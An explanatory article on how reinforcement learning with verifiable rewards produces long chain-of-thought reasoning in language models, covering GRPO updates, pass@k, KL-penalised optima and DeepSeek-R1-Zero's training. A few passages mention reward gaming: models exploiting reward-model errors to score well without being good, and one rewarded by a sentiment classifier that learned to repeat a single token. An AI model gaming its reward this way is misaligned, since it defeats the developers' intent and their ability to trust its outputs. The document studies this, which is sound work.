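# How reinforcement learning on checkable mathematics and science problems produces chain-of-thought reasoning in language models

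## How a base model is trained to reason at length

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the program checks their final answers. Training then makes the solutions with correct answers more likely and the others less likely. After enough training on mathematics, science and programming problems, models tend to write at length before they answer. In this reasoning-style output, they plan, check earlier steps, backtrack and try alternatives. OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek brought the method to prominence in late 2024 and early 2025. By 2026 it had become the dominant way to train reasoning models after text prediction, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

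Researchers still disagree about whether the training only brings out solutions the model could already write or can also add new ones.

### A language model as a distribution over texts

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu et al., 2022) defines a language model as a model that estimates a probability distribution over text. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Drawing one token after another from these probabilities produces a sample. The model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to every possible reply to a prompt.

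Take the prompt "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" Three sorts of continuation might have these probabilities (the numbers are invented), with the remainder spread over everything else:

| Continuation | Probability |
|---|---|
| "78", the result of counting 1 as a prime | 20% |
| A list of the eight primes, a running total, and "77" | 5% |
| "What is the product of all prime numbers less than 20?" | 10% |

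The last row is a reasonable prediction because questions on web pages often come in lists. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, and nothing in that training favours answering a question over adding another. Each later stage of training changes the numbers in the right-hand column.

Developers often end text-prediction training with mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data. *ReMiT* (2026) describes it as a shift from general web text towards science, code and reasoning material, though *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. Next usually comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example texts, such as worked solutions, that people or other models wrote. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces the texts itself, a scoring procedure grades them, and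 training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Zero RL applies RLVR directly to a base model, with no worked examples first.

Papers on this subject use the term "base model" inconsistently. DeepSeek's base model had no reward training, but the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), acknowledges that its web data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as pages of answers generated by OpenAI's models. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses "base model" for the starting point of an RL run, even when that model had already been trained to imitate a reasoning model's output.

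### From prompting to reinforcement learning

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, credit earlier projects with training models to write step-by-step working, from scratch in 2017 and by fine-tuning in 2021. Such training needs a large set of good worked solutions, which take a lot of work to create. Wei and colleagues instead used only prompting, putting eight worked examples before each question. One question asked how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only final answers, but when they included working, it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. The paper called these intermediate steps a chain of thought, and the term now covers whatever a model writes between the question and its final answer.

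On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models. Models with far fewer than about 100 billion parameters did not improve, and the reasoning they wrote was fluent but illogical. Two controls suggest that the written reasoning itself helped. Accuracy stayed about the same as without a chain of thought when the model wrote only a row of dots before the answer, or wrote its reasoning after the answer.

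Kojima and colleagues then dropped the examples and added the sentence "Let's think step by step." On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of an instruction-following version of GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7%. PaLM, which had no instruction training, went from 12.5% to 43.0%. Both prompting techniques changed which continuations were probable without altering the model's parameters, so the model must already have been able to produce the step-by-step solutions.

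At about the same time, researchers began training models on chains of thought that the models had written themselves. Lambert traces this work in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of an online textbook. STaR and TRICE, in 2022 and 2023, used known correct answers to improve a model's own chains, and VinePPO gave mathematics solutions a reward of one or zero. These projects either stayed small or improved a model's mathematics while weakening its other abilities.

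The large jump in accuracy came with o1, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024). On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of problems on average and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt per problem. Its accuracy rose both with more RL and with more time spent on the chain of thought. OpenAI withheld the raw chains from users, and the announcement gave no algorithm or training data. *Tulu 3* (November 2024), the report on a family of open models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 with open weights and an account of its training. The account also covers DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a variant trained with RL directly from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning first.

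Lambert reports in *The Rise of Reasoning Models* that several sources found RL for reasoning workable only with models from about 2024 onwards. This suggests that a base model needs a certain level of ability before the method works.

### The training loop

A training step begins with sampling solutions from the model. DeepSeek sampled 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, for a total of 512 per step. Solutions to the same question differ because each is sampled separately from the model's output distribution.

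A program then has to find the final answer in each text. The prompt or the training data usually fixes where the answer goes. In DeepSeek's template for R1-Zero, the reasoning goes between one pair of markers and the answer between another. Many projects have the model put its answer in a box, a mathematical typesetting convention that a simple text search can find. In the primes example, which comes from Lambert, the program extracts 77, compares it with the stored answer and returns a reward of 1. A solution ending in 78 gets 0. Extraction can be crude. In their prompting experiments, Kojima and colleagues took the first number they found, so "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375.

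Each step ends by updating the model's parameters. *ReSyn* (2026) describes this update as raising the likelihood of solutions with a positive reward and lowering that of incorrect ones. The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each solution against the others to the same question. If 4 of 16 are correct, the update makes those 4 more likely and the other 12 less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same, and the question contributes nothing to the reward signal. If the model gets a question right once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 contains at least one correct solution only about 15% of the time. The next step samples solutions from the updated model.

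The reward normally depends on the final answer alone. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, make this explicit by treating the model as a distribution over pairs, each made up of a chain of thought and an answer. The quantity that RLVR maximises, for a given question, is the total probability of the correct answer:

P(correct answer | question) = Σ P(chain | question) × P(correct answer | question, chain)

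The sum includes all possible chains. A chain in clear English and a chain of apparent gibberish count equally if they lead to the correct answer equally often. A solution to the primes question could wrongly count 1 as a prime, make an addition error that lowers the total by 1, arrive at 77 and receive the full reward. Such coincidences do happen, though perhaps rarely on easy problems. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had ended in correct GSM8K answers and found two that had reached them by coincidence.

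The RLVR update acts on the whole text, including the chain, and over many samples it favours chains that tend to precede correct answers. Sullivan and Koller's claim that RLVR puts no optimisation pressure on the chain is therefore right only about the chain's wording and logic. Some projects also score the chain directly. DeepSeek used a format reward for placing the reasoning between its markers and, in training R1, also rewarded the share of words in the intended language. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) notes that developers can score parts of the reasoning that are themselves verifiable.

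### What a program can check

A task suits RLVR when a short computation can separate right answers from wrong ones. The data for DeepSeek-R1 show where that line fell in practice:

| Task | Form of the answer | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 26,000 questions | Number, expression or equation | Match with the reference answer |
| Physics, chemistry, biology and related subjects, 22,000 questions | One of four to eight options | Match with the correct option |
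| Logic, 15,000 questions | Option or number | Automatic check of the answer |
| Algorithm problems, 17,000 | A program | Hidden test cases |
| Helpfulness, 66,000 questions | Free text | A second model trained on ranked responses |

DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Proofs in ordinary prose are hard to check, but a computer can check proofs in a formal language, and Lambert lists theorem proving among the earlier uses of verification as a training signal. Science questions need not be multiple-choice. *SHARP* (2025) describes zero RL on generated physics, chemistry and biology problems with verified reference answers. A drawback of multiple choice is that a blind guess among four options earns the reward a quarter of the time, and the reward also reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess.

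An essay, an explanation or a piece of advice has no reference answer to match. For these, developers mostly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's judgements scores the answers. The reward model only approximates those judgements. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that training can exploit its errors, producing texts that score well without being good. DeepSeek gave this risk as its reason for not using learned reward models on the reasoning tasks.

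### Pass@k and KL divergence

Much of the later evidence rests on two measures. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed how far apart they can be. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. They also gave three example problems on which a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. For independent attempts, pass@k then follows from the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k:

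| Chance per attempt (p) | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.84 | above 0.99 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

With 100 attempts, the first two problems look alike, although the model is far more reliable on one of them. Increasing k, the number of attempts, shifts the measurement from how reliably the model solves problems to which ones it can solve at all.

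In practice nobody knows p, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain at least one correct sample. Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct and k is 3. Of the 120 ways to choose three samples from ten, 56 include neither correct one, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

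KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum, over all texts, of P(text) × ln(P(text)/Q(text)). It is zero when the two agree, and swapping P and Q can change it. If P splits its probability 50–50 between two texts and Q splits it 90–10, the divergence from P to Q is 0.51 and from Q to P it is 0.37. Many RL recipes subtract a multiple of a KL divergence from the reward, which keeps the model near its starting point.

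Language drift is the movement of a model's text, especially its chain of thought, away from ordinary human language. Sullivan and Koller define it as the average KL divergence from human language to the model's output. This definition works in proofs, but experiments need a substitute because nobody can compute the full distribution of human language.

### Sharpening or discovery

Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, ask whether RL sharpens the base model's distribution of responses or discovers new chains of reasoning. Sharpening means making solutions the base model could already produce more likely, for example by raising the success rate on a problem from one in five to four in five. Discovery means the trained model produces solutions the base model almost never produced. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses "sharpening" more narrowly, to mean shifting a model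 towards the responses it is already most certain of. RLVR uses an outside check, so it can also favour a correct solution to which the model gave a low probability.

The word "practically" matters in the definition of discovery because, as Wu and colleagues explain, a standard language model gives every finite text some probability above zero. Many correct solutions are still so improbable that no realistic number of samples would include one. Wu and colleagues therefore count a question as within a model's empirical support if at least one of a fixed number of samples passes the check. Effective support applies the same idea to solutions, and covers those that a model produces often enough to appear in a feasible number of samples.

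Whether a researcher reports discovery or sharpening can then depend on how many samples they draw from the base model. A solution with a probability of one in a million has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a thousand samples and a 63% chance of appearing in a million. If training makes that solution common, a researcher would probably report discovery after drawing a thousand samples from the base model, but sharpening after drawing several million.

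*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the debate over whether RL only sharpens abilities the base model already has as unresolved. It presents the argument for sharpening that RL never introduces token choices from outside the base model's distribution. Taken literally, this settles little, because the base model gives almost every token some probability. A stronger version of the argument is that RLVR can only reward solutions the model samples. The reply is that each update changes what the model is likely to sample next, so a solution it would almost never produce at the start may become likely enough to appear partway through training. Whether this happens in real training runs is an empirical question.

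### Is reasoning a special case?

A separate question is whether reasoning-style output is one example of a general effect that RL has on any language model, whatever the reward. People who say it is may mean any of three things.

They may mean that RLVR and RLHF have the same objective, which is close to true by construction. *Tulu 3* describes RLVR as the existing RLHF objective with a verification function in place of the reward model, and Lambert teaches the two as the same algorithms with different scoring.

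A stronger claim is that RL changes the output distribution in the same way under any reward, for instance by concentrating probability on fewer kinds of answer. A shared objective makes this plausible but does not guarantee it, because the change also depends on which texts the model samples and which of them score well. Testing it requires comparing the distributions before and after training under several rewards.

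Earlier experience counts against the strongest claim, that other rewards would generally also lead to long, self-checking text. Early RLHF did make answers longer, but according to Lambert the extra length brought only marginal gains. Sullivan and Koller cite a case in which a model rewarded by a sentiment classifier learned to repeat a single token.

Reasoning-style output also appears outside mathematics. When Lambert asked for a short poem about a goldfish, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model V3 wrote one immediately, while R1 first produced several paragraphs on imagery, movement and rhyme. This behavior may have carried over from mathematics, or it may have come from R1's training on general prompts, where DeepSeek rewarded the same format. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to take a model that doesn't already behave this way and train it with rewards only for open-ended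 writing.

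## What the training objective implies about the outputs

The RLVR update is simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so explains some of the changes in a model's outputs, including part of their growth in length.

### One GRPO update

Suppose GRPO samples eight solutions to a question and the checker accepts two. The rewards are then two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the update for that solution:

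advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Each correct solution gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

Every token in a solution receives the same advantage (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*). If a correct solution includes a wrong turn and a recovery, the update reinforces both. As the training program updates the model, it computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. Once that ratio has moved far enough in the intended direction, the token stops contributing to the update. This limit, called clipping, prevents one batch of samples from changing the model too much.

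Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, reduce the first update from a group to one line, leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and the length of the solutions:

update = σ × (average direction of the correct solutions − average direction of the wrong ones)

A solution's direction is the change in parameters that raises its log-probability fastest. The factor σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When k of G solutions are correct, σ equals √(k(G − k))/G. In a group of eight, σ is 0.33 with one correct solution, 0.43 with two and 0.50 with four.

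If all eight solutions are wrong, or all eight are correct, σ is zero, so the group contributes nothing. For a question with success rate p, a group of G solutions has one of these two outcomes with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems for which other researchers had recorded how often Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 64 attempts. They found that 44% of groups would produce no update with eight samples per question, and 17% with 64 samples. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples more questions to replace them.

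### How the update can lengthen wrong answers

Standard GRPO also divides each solution's contribution by its number of tokens. In the example, a wrong solution of 100 tokens receives a push of −0.0058 per token, while a wrong solution of 1,000 tokens receives −0.00058. Liu and colleagues pointed out that this penalises long mistakes less than short ones, so the model's wrong answers tend to get longer. Among correct solutions, shorter ones are favoured because each of their tokens gets a larger positive push. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that the overall effect favours longer responses when accuracy is low and shorter ones when it is high.

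Liu and colleagues proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right", which removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. The advantages in the example become +0.75 and −0.25, and a token counts equally in long and short solutions.

Liu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. In both runs, the solutions grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO largely prevented this further growth. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter without reducing accuracy. Some of the lengthening that researchers had taken as a sign of emerging reasoning therefore came from the way GRPO averages over tokens. The same flaw affected projects that used PPO, an older algorithm. PPO's formula does not divide by length, but all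 five open-source implementations that Liu and colleagues examined did.

Researchers disagree about how much this bias matters. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, it has little influence in GRPO because the positive and negative contributions roughly balance within each step. The paper reports a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that compares the probabilities of whole responses. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong responses tended to be longer than correct ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO. This fits Liu and colleagues' account, but it is weak evidence on its own because hard questions may produce both longer attempts and more mistakes.

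The alternatives have drawbacks too. DAPO averages over all the tokens in a group, and *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) shows that this gives more weight to whichever set of solutions, correct or wrong, is longer on average. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO has smaller biases but noisier updates.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solves. In large groups, GRPO weights an improvement on a question by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate on that question. The weight is 2 for a question the model solves half the time and about 4.6 for one it solves 5% of the time. Liu and colleagues call this a bias, but it may help with hard questions. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 questions and found that GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter to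 99%, compared with 88% for Dr. GRPO. Each simulated question had its own single parameter, so the result may not carry over to a language model, where all questions share the same parameters.

### The distribution that maximises the objective

A single update gives only the direction of change. To find out where many updates might lead, one can ask which output distribution would maximise the objective. Write P₀ for the base model's distribution over texts y, P for the trained model's, and r(y) for the reward. With a KL penalty, the objective for one question is:

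J(P) = Σ P(y) r(y) − β × KL(P‖P₀)

The coefficient β sets how much reward the model must gain to justify moving away from the base model. The best distribution multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the reward:

P*(y) = P₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of P₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all texts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why P* is best, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

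r(y) = β ln(P*(y)/P₀(y)) + β ln Z

Putting this into the objective makes P₀ cancel:

J(P) = Σ P(y) [β ln(P*(y)/P₀(y)) + β ln Z − β ln(P(y)/P₀(y))] = β ln Z − β × KL(P‖P*)

The term β ln Z does not depend on P. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so J is highest when P equals P*. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves this identity for any bounded reward.

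When the reward is 1 or 0, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct solution by e^(1/β) and then rescales all probabilities so they sum to 1. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so if the base model solves a question 1% of the time, the optimal model solves it 99.6% of the time. If the base model solves a question once in a million attempts, the optimal model solves it only 2.2% of the time at β = 0.1, but 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05.

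The formula is compatible with both sides of the debate between sharpening and discovery. The optimum, P*, only sharpens in the sense that it keeps the relative probabilities of correct solutions. If the base model wrote one correct solution three times as often as another, so does P*. But a small β can make a correct solution that had a one-in-a-million probability under the base model almost certain, which most researchers would call discovery.

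### The Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the same formula as a Bayesian update. The base model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence from the reward, and P* is the posterior. Training adjusts the parameters to bring the model as close as possible to this posterior.

The interpretation is easiest to follow for RLVR if one subtracts 1 from every reward. This leaves P* unchanged, because Z absorbs the difference. A correct solution now has a weight of 1 and a wrong one has a weight of e^(−1/β), which is about 0.00005 at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, the wrong solutions lose all their weight. What remains is the base model's distribution given that the answer is correct. Anyone with a checker could sample from this distribution without training, by drawing solutions from the base model and throwing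 away the wrong ones. Korbak and colleagues describe such filtering as another way to reach the same kind of target. (Power sampling, which favours texts to which the base model already gives a high probability, needs no checker.)

They also argue that the KL penalty, more than the reward maximisation, explains why RL works on language models. Without the penalty, the best distribution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. They cite projects in translation, summarisation and dialogue in which models trained for reward alone became less fluent and less varied. The argument is weaker for mathematics because many texts tie for the top reward. A model would be optimal whether it wrote a wide variety of correct solutions or always repeated the same one.

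### The same formula for other rewards

The derivation does not depend on the source of the reward r(y), which could be a checker's verdict, a reward model's score or a sentiment classifier's output. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) states the result for a general reward, provided Z is finite.

With a KL penalty, RLVR and RLHF have the same form of objective and therefore the same form of solution, so in that sense reasoning is not a special case. How the outputs change depends on the reward r. A reward that is equal for all texts leaves the base model unchanged, and a reward for brevity makes its answers shorter. Long, self-checking text becomes more common only if it scores higher than the alternatives.

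### A model that can change only its style

An example with invented numbers shows how a reward for correct answers can produce long ones. A base model gives short answers to mathematics problems 90% of the time, and 5% of those answers are correct. The other 10% of the time, it writes long answers in which it checks its own steps, and 55% of those are correct. Its overall accuracy is 10%.

Now assume that training can change how often the model uses each style, but not how often each style succeeds. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the best shares then follow the same exponential formula, with a style's success rate in place of the reward:

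new share ∝ base share × exp(success rate/β)

The base odds of a long answer are 1 to 9. The formula multiplies them by exp((0.55 − 0.05)/β). At β = 1/3, this factor is e^1.5, or about 4.5, and the share of long answers rises from 10% to 33%. At β = 0.1, the factor is e^5, or about 148, and the share rises to 94%.

The table compares this with a model that could change the probability of every text separately:

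| β | Long share, only style can change | Accuracy | Long share, any text can change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1/3 | 33% | 22% | 40% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 52% | 55% | above 99.9% |

If training can change the model's outputs without restriction, the model becomes far more accurate, but the share of long answers rises only to 55%. This is because correct short answers gain as much as correct long ones, and short answers made up 45% of the base model's correct answers. A model could learn to give reliable short answers to training questions by memorising them, but for a new question it would have to work out the answer within a short text. Almost all answers become long only when training cannot make the short ones reliable.

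Real training approaches its target in many small steps, which can favour long answers even without an exponential formula. Suppose each round keeps only the correct samples, trains the model to match their mix of styles, and samples again. If the success rates stay fixed, each round multiplies the odds of a long answer by the ratio of those rates, 0.55/0.05, or 11. The share of long answers rises from 10% to 55%, then 93%, then 99%.

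*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) proves that reinforcement learning makes long answers more common in a simplified setting. The task was to find the parity of a string of bits, which is whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. Long training examples gave the running parity after each bit, and short ones gave only the final result. The model learned to get the long answers right but could only guess at the short ones. Because long answers were correct twice as often, the odds of the model producing one doubled in each round of reinforcement learning.

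Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, showed the same pattern. The models trained on 50-bit strings, and 25% of the examples were long. After more than 10 million examples of text prediction, their most probable answers were still short and no better than guesses. RL then raised accuracy to 100% with a tiny fraction of that number of samples, and the answers grew from one token to 50. RL failed on the multiplication of seven-digit numbers with only 10% long examples, because text prediction had never taught the models the long method.

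The assumption of fixed success rates is only roughly true. Chen, Li and Zou sorted models' solutions to arithmetic and competition problems into patterns. After RL, the models used the more successful patterns more often, while a pattern's own success rate sometimes barely changed. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model two methods for solving arithmetic puzzles, then trained it with GRPO on harder ones. Most of the improvement came from choosing the right method for each puzzle, but the model also became more accurate when it used the right method. The two-style example leaves out both effects.

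### Why longer text can raise accuracy

The example simply assumed that long answers are correct more often. The theory of computation provides one reason why this can be so.

A transformer produces each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers. One pass can do many computations in parallel, but only a limited number of steps that each depend on the one before. The next pass can read the new token and continue from there, so writing more tokens allows longer sequences of dependent steps.

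To find the final order of five cups after a written list of 100 shuffles, a person would write down the arrangement after each shuffle and apply the next one to it. To count how many shuffles move the cup in the first position, one could check all 100 at once and add up the results.

Researchers make this precise by comparing a single pass with TC⁰, a class of circuits whose depth stays the same however long the input is. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought within this class. Tracking five objects through a list of rearrangements is widely conjectured to be outside it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proved that transformers can do this tracking if the number of intermediate steps grows in proportion to the input length. With polynomially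 many steps, they can compute everything that polynomial-size circuits can. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) found that the steps add little if their number grows only logarithmically.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this on the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Four-layer transformers that wrote the running result after each rearrangement were always correct, for lists of up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, the same as guessing. A chain that skipped some of the results was also no better than guessing. Models trained without a chain kept track of about 8 rearrangements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

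He and colleagues also trained some of the models further with RL, rewarding only the final answer. These models reached 71–80% accuracy with their chains and again fell to chance without them. On tasks like this, once the list is long enough, no amount of training can make short answers reliable, so RL can raise accuracy only through longer answers.

Ordinary mathematics problems are harder to classify, because nobody knows how much of the work in them is serial. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that writing out steps helped only on serial tasks. It also cites a 2021 experiment on the GSM8K word problems, in which a 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% with intermediate steps and 5.2% after training to answer without them.

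Long answers can also make a task easier to learn even when a model could compute the result without them. A small transformer can compute parity in a single pass. The models that Tsilivis and colleagues trained could not learn to do this from the examples they had, but they easily learned the long method.

The theory proves that suitable parameters exist for a transformer with a chain of thought, but not that RL or any other training will find them. It also gives no special role to checking or backtracking, since a plain list of intermediate results is enough for the proofs. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites work in which accuracy rises with the length of the chain only up to a point, then falls as errors accumulate.

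### Where real training departs from the formula

Many recipes drop the KL penalty. In RLHF, the penalty keeps the model near the texts on which the reward model is accurate. Liu and colleagues argue that a program that checks answers does not have this weakness, so they set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero, which also saves memory and computation. Chen, Li and Zou give 0.001 as a typical value where recipes keep the penalty. At β = 0, all distributions over correct solutions score equally well, so which one the model ends up with depends on the starting model, the samples it happens to draw and the details of the updates. The objective also no longer has a term that keeps the chain's wording near the base model's, so its language can drift.

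GRPO does not exactly maximise the objective even with the penalty, because it standardises the rewards within each group. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives separate conditions under which GRPO stops changing the model's output distribution. It finds that the penalty has less effect as the model concentrates its probability on a single output.

Training may also stop long before it reaches any optimum. An update can strengthen a reasoning pattern only when the pattern appears in the samples, so a rare one becomes more common slowly at first. In the analysis by Chen, Li and Zou, the best pattern takes longest to become dominant when a more common, second-best pattern also does better than the model's average. Their upper bound on this time then grows faster than exponentially as the best pattern becomes rarer. An upper bound does not prove that training is this slow,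 but the rare-pattern case they simulated did take much longer.

The formula and real training differ most for rare solutions. Suppose the base model solves a question with probability 0.001. At β = 0.1, the formula gives a probability of about 96% after training. In a GRPO run with 16 samples per question, the chance that a group contains at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%. If the model does not change in the meantime, the question has to come up about 63 times on average before a correct solution appears. That solution then gets an advantage of +3.87, compared with −0.26 for each of the 15 wrong ones. Groups of 256 would contain a correct solution about 23% of the time but would require 16 times as many samples.

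RL on easier questions may help a model solve a hard question for which it has never sampled a correct solution, because the model uses the same parameters for both. If checking intermediate results earns rewards on the easier questions, the model may start to check its work on the hard one too. Liu and colleagues conclude that RL cannot improve a model that never samples a correct solution, which is true if the model trains on the hard question alone.

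## Large training runs that began from a base model

In January 2025 DeepSeek published a detailed account of zero RL on a very large base model, and in July 2026 a second group repeated the approach on a larger one. Both runs greatly improved accuracy. It is harder to tell how much of the reasoning in their outputs came from RL, because both base models had already learned from enormous amounts of text, and outsiders know little about its contents.

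### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The run started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek's prompt template separated the reasoning from the answer but included no instructions to reflect or use a particular strategy, because the company wanted to see which habits would develop during training. The accuracy and format rewards did not depend on how long the reasoning was or whether it included any checking.

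On AIME 2024, the model's average accuracy with one attempt per question started at 15.6%. By the end of training it had reached 71.0% according to the first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, or 77.9% according to the revised version and a Nature Asia press release about the paper *Nature* published in September 2025. A year's contest has 30 questions, so the model went from about 5 correct answers to about 21 or 23. The revised version also reports a higher score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (75.8% instead of 73.3%), but the same scores on MATH-500 and two programming tests.

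Most of the improvement came on hard problems. On the MATH dataset, which sorts competition problems into five difficulty levels, accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90–95%. On the hardest level it rose from about 55% to 90% over the whole run.

The average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek also counted ten words that three experts had chosen as signs of reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "however" and "check". Their count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek concludes that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages. But DeepSeek also raised the maximum response length at step 8,200, so the late increase in "wait" may partly reflect the higher limit.

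DeepSeek's best-known example comes from an intermediate version of the model. The problem was to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returned to the original equation and started again. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" and said the model had learned to spend more time on a problem by re-evaluating its first approach. The printed part of the new attempt begins with the same squaring, so it shows the model starting over but not finding a better method.

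### Why R1 added worked examples and further stages

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, and the model followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems and says its main motivation was user experience.

DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on several thousand long worked examples. It sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators and DeepSeek's chat model V3 then rewrote the reasoning in a conversational style and in a single language. After this fine-tuning, DeepSeek trained the model with RL on reasoning tasks. It then went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these were correct solutions sampled from the model from the first round of RL, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and factual questions. DeepSeek then ran a final round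 of RL on a mix of reasoning tasks and general requests.

The table shows the scores after each stage. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad for high-school students, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and ArenaHard uses a language model to judge answers to open-ended requests.

| Version | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | IF-Eval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 46.6% | 53.6% |
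| Base model after worked examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| After RL on reasoning tasks | 74.0% | 73.9% | 72.0% | 73.2% |
| Base model after 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 77.3% | 78.1% | 75.6% |
| R1, after the final RL | 79.8% | 78.8% | 83.3% | 92.3% |

The extra stages made the model much more useful but hardly better at mathematics. R1 scored only slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME and about nine points lower on CNMO. The model that learned only from the worked examples scored 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME. DeepSeek attributes this gap to the small number of examples.

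The stages also changed the style of the reasoning. R1 often writes "I", while R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek cautions that R1's vivid reasoning style mainly reflects choices made by the company's staff and is not a sign of human-like intelligence. R1-Zero therefore shows more clearly what RL does to a base model.

### Reflection before any reinforcement learning

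Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports DeepSeek's view that rewarding correct answers led the model to learn its own strategies, such as checking its work. If RL created this behaviour, the base model should show little or none of it.

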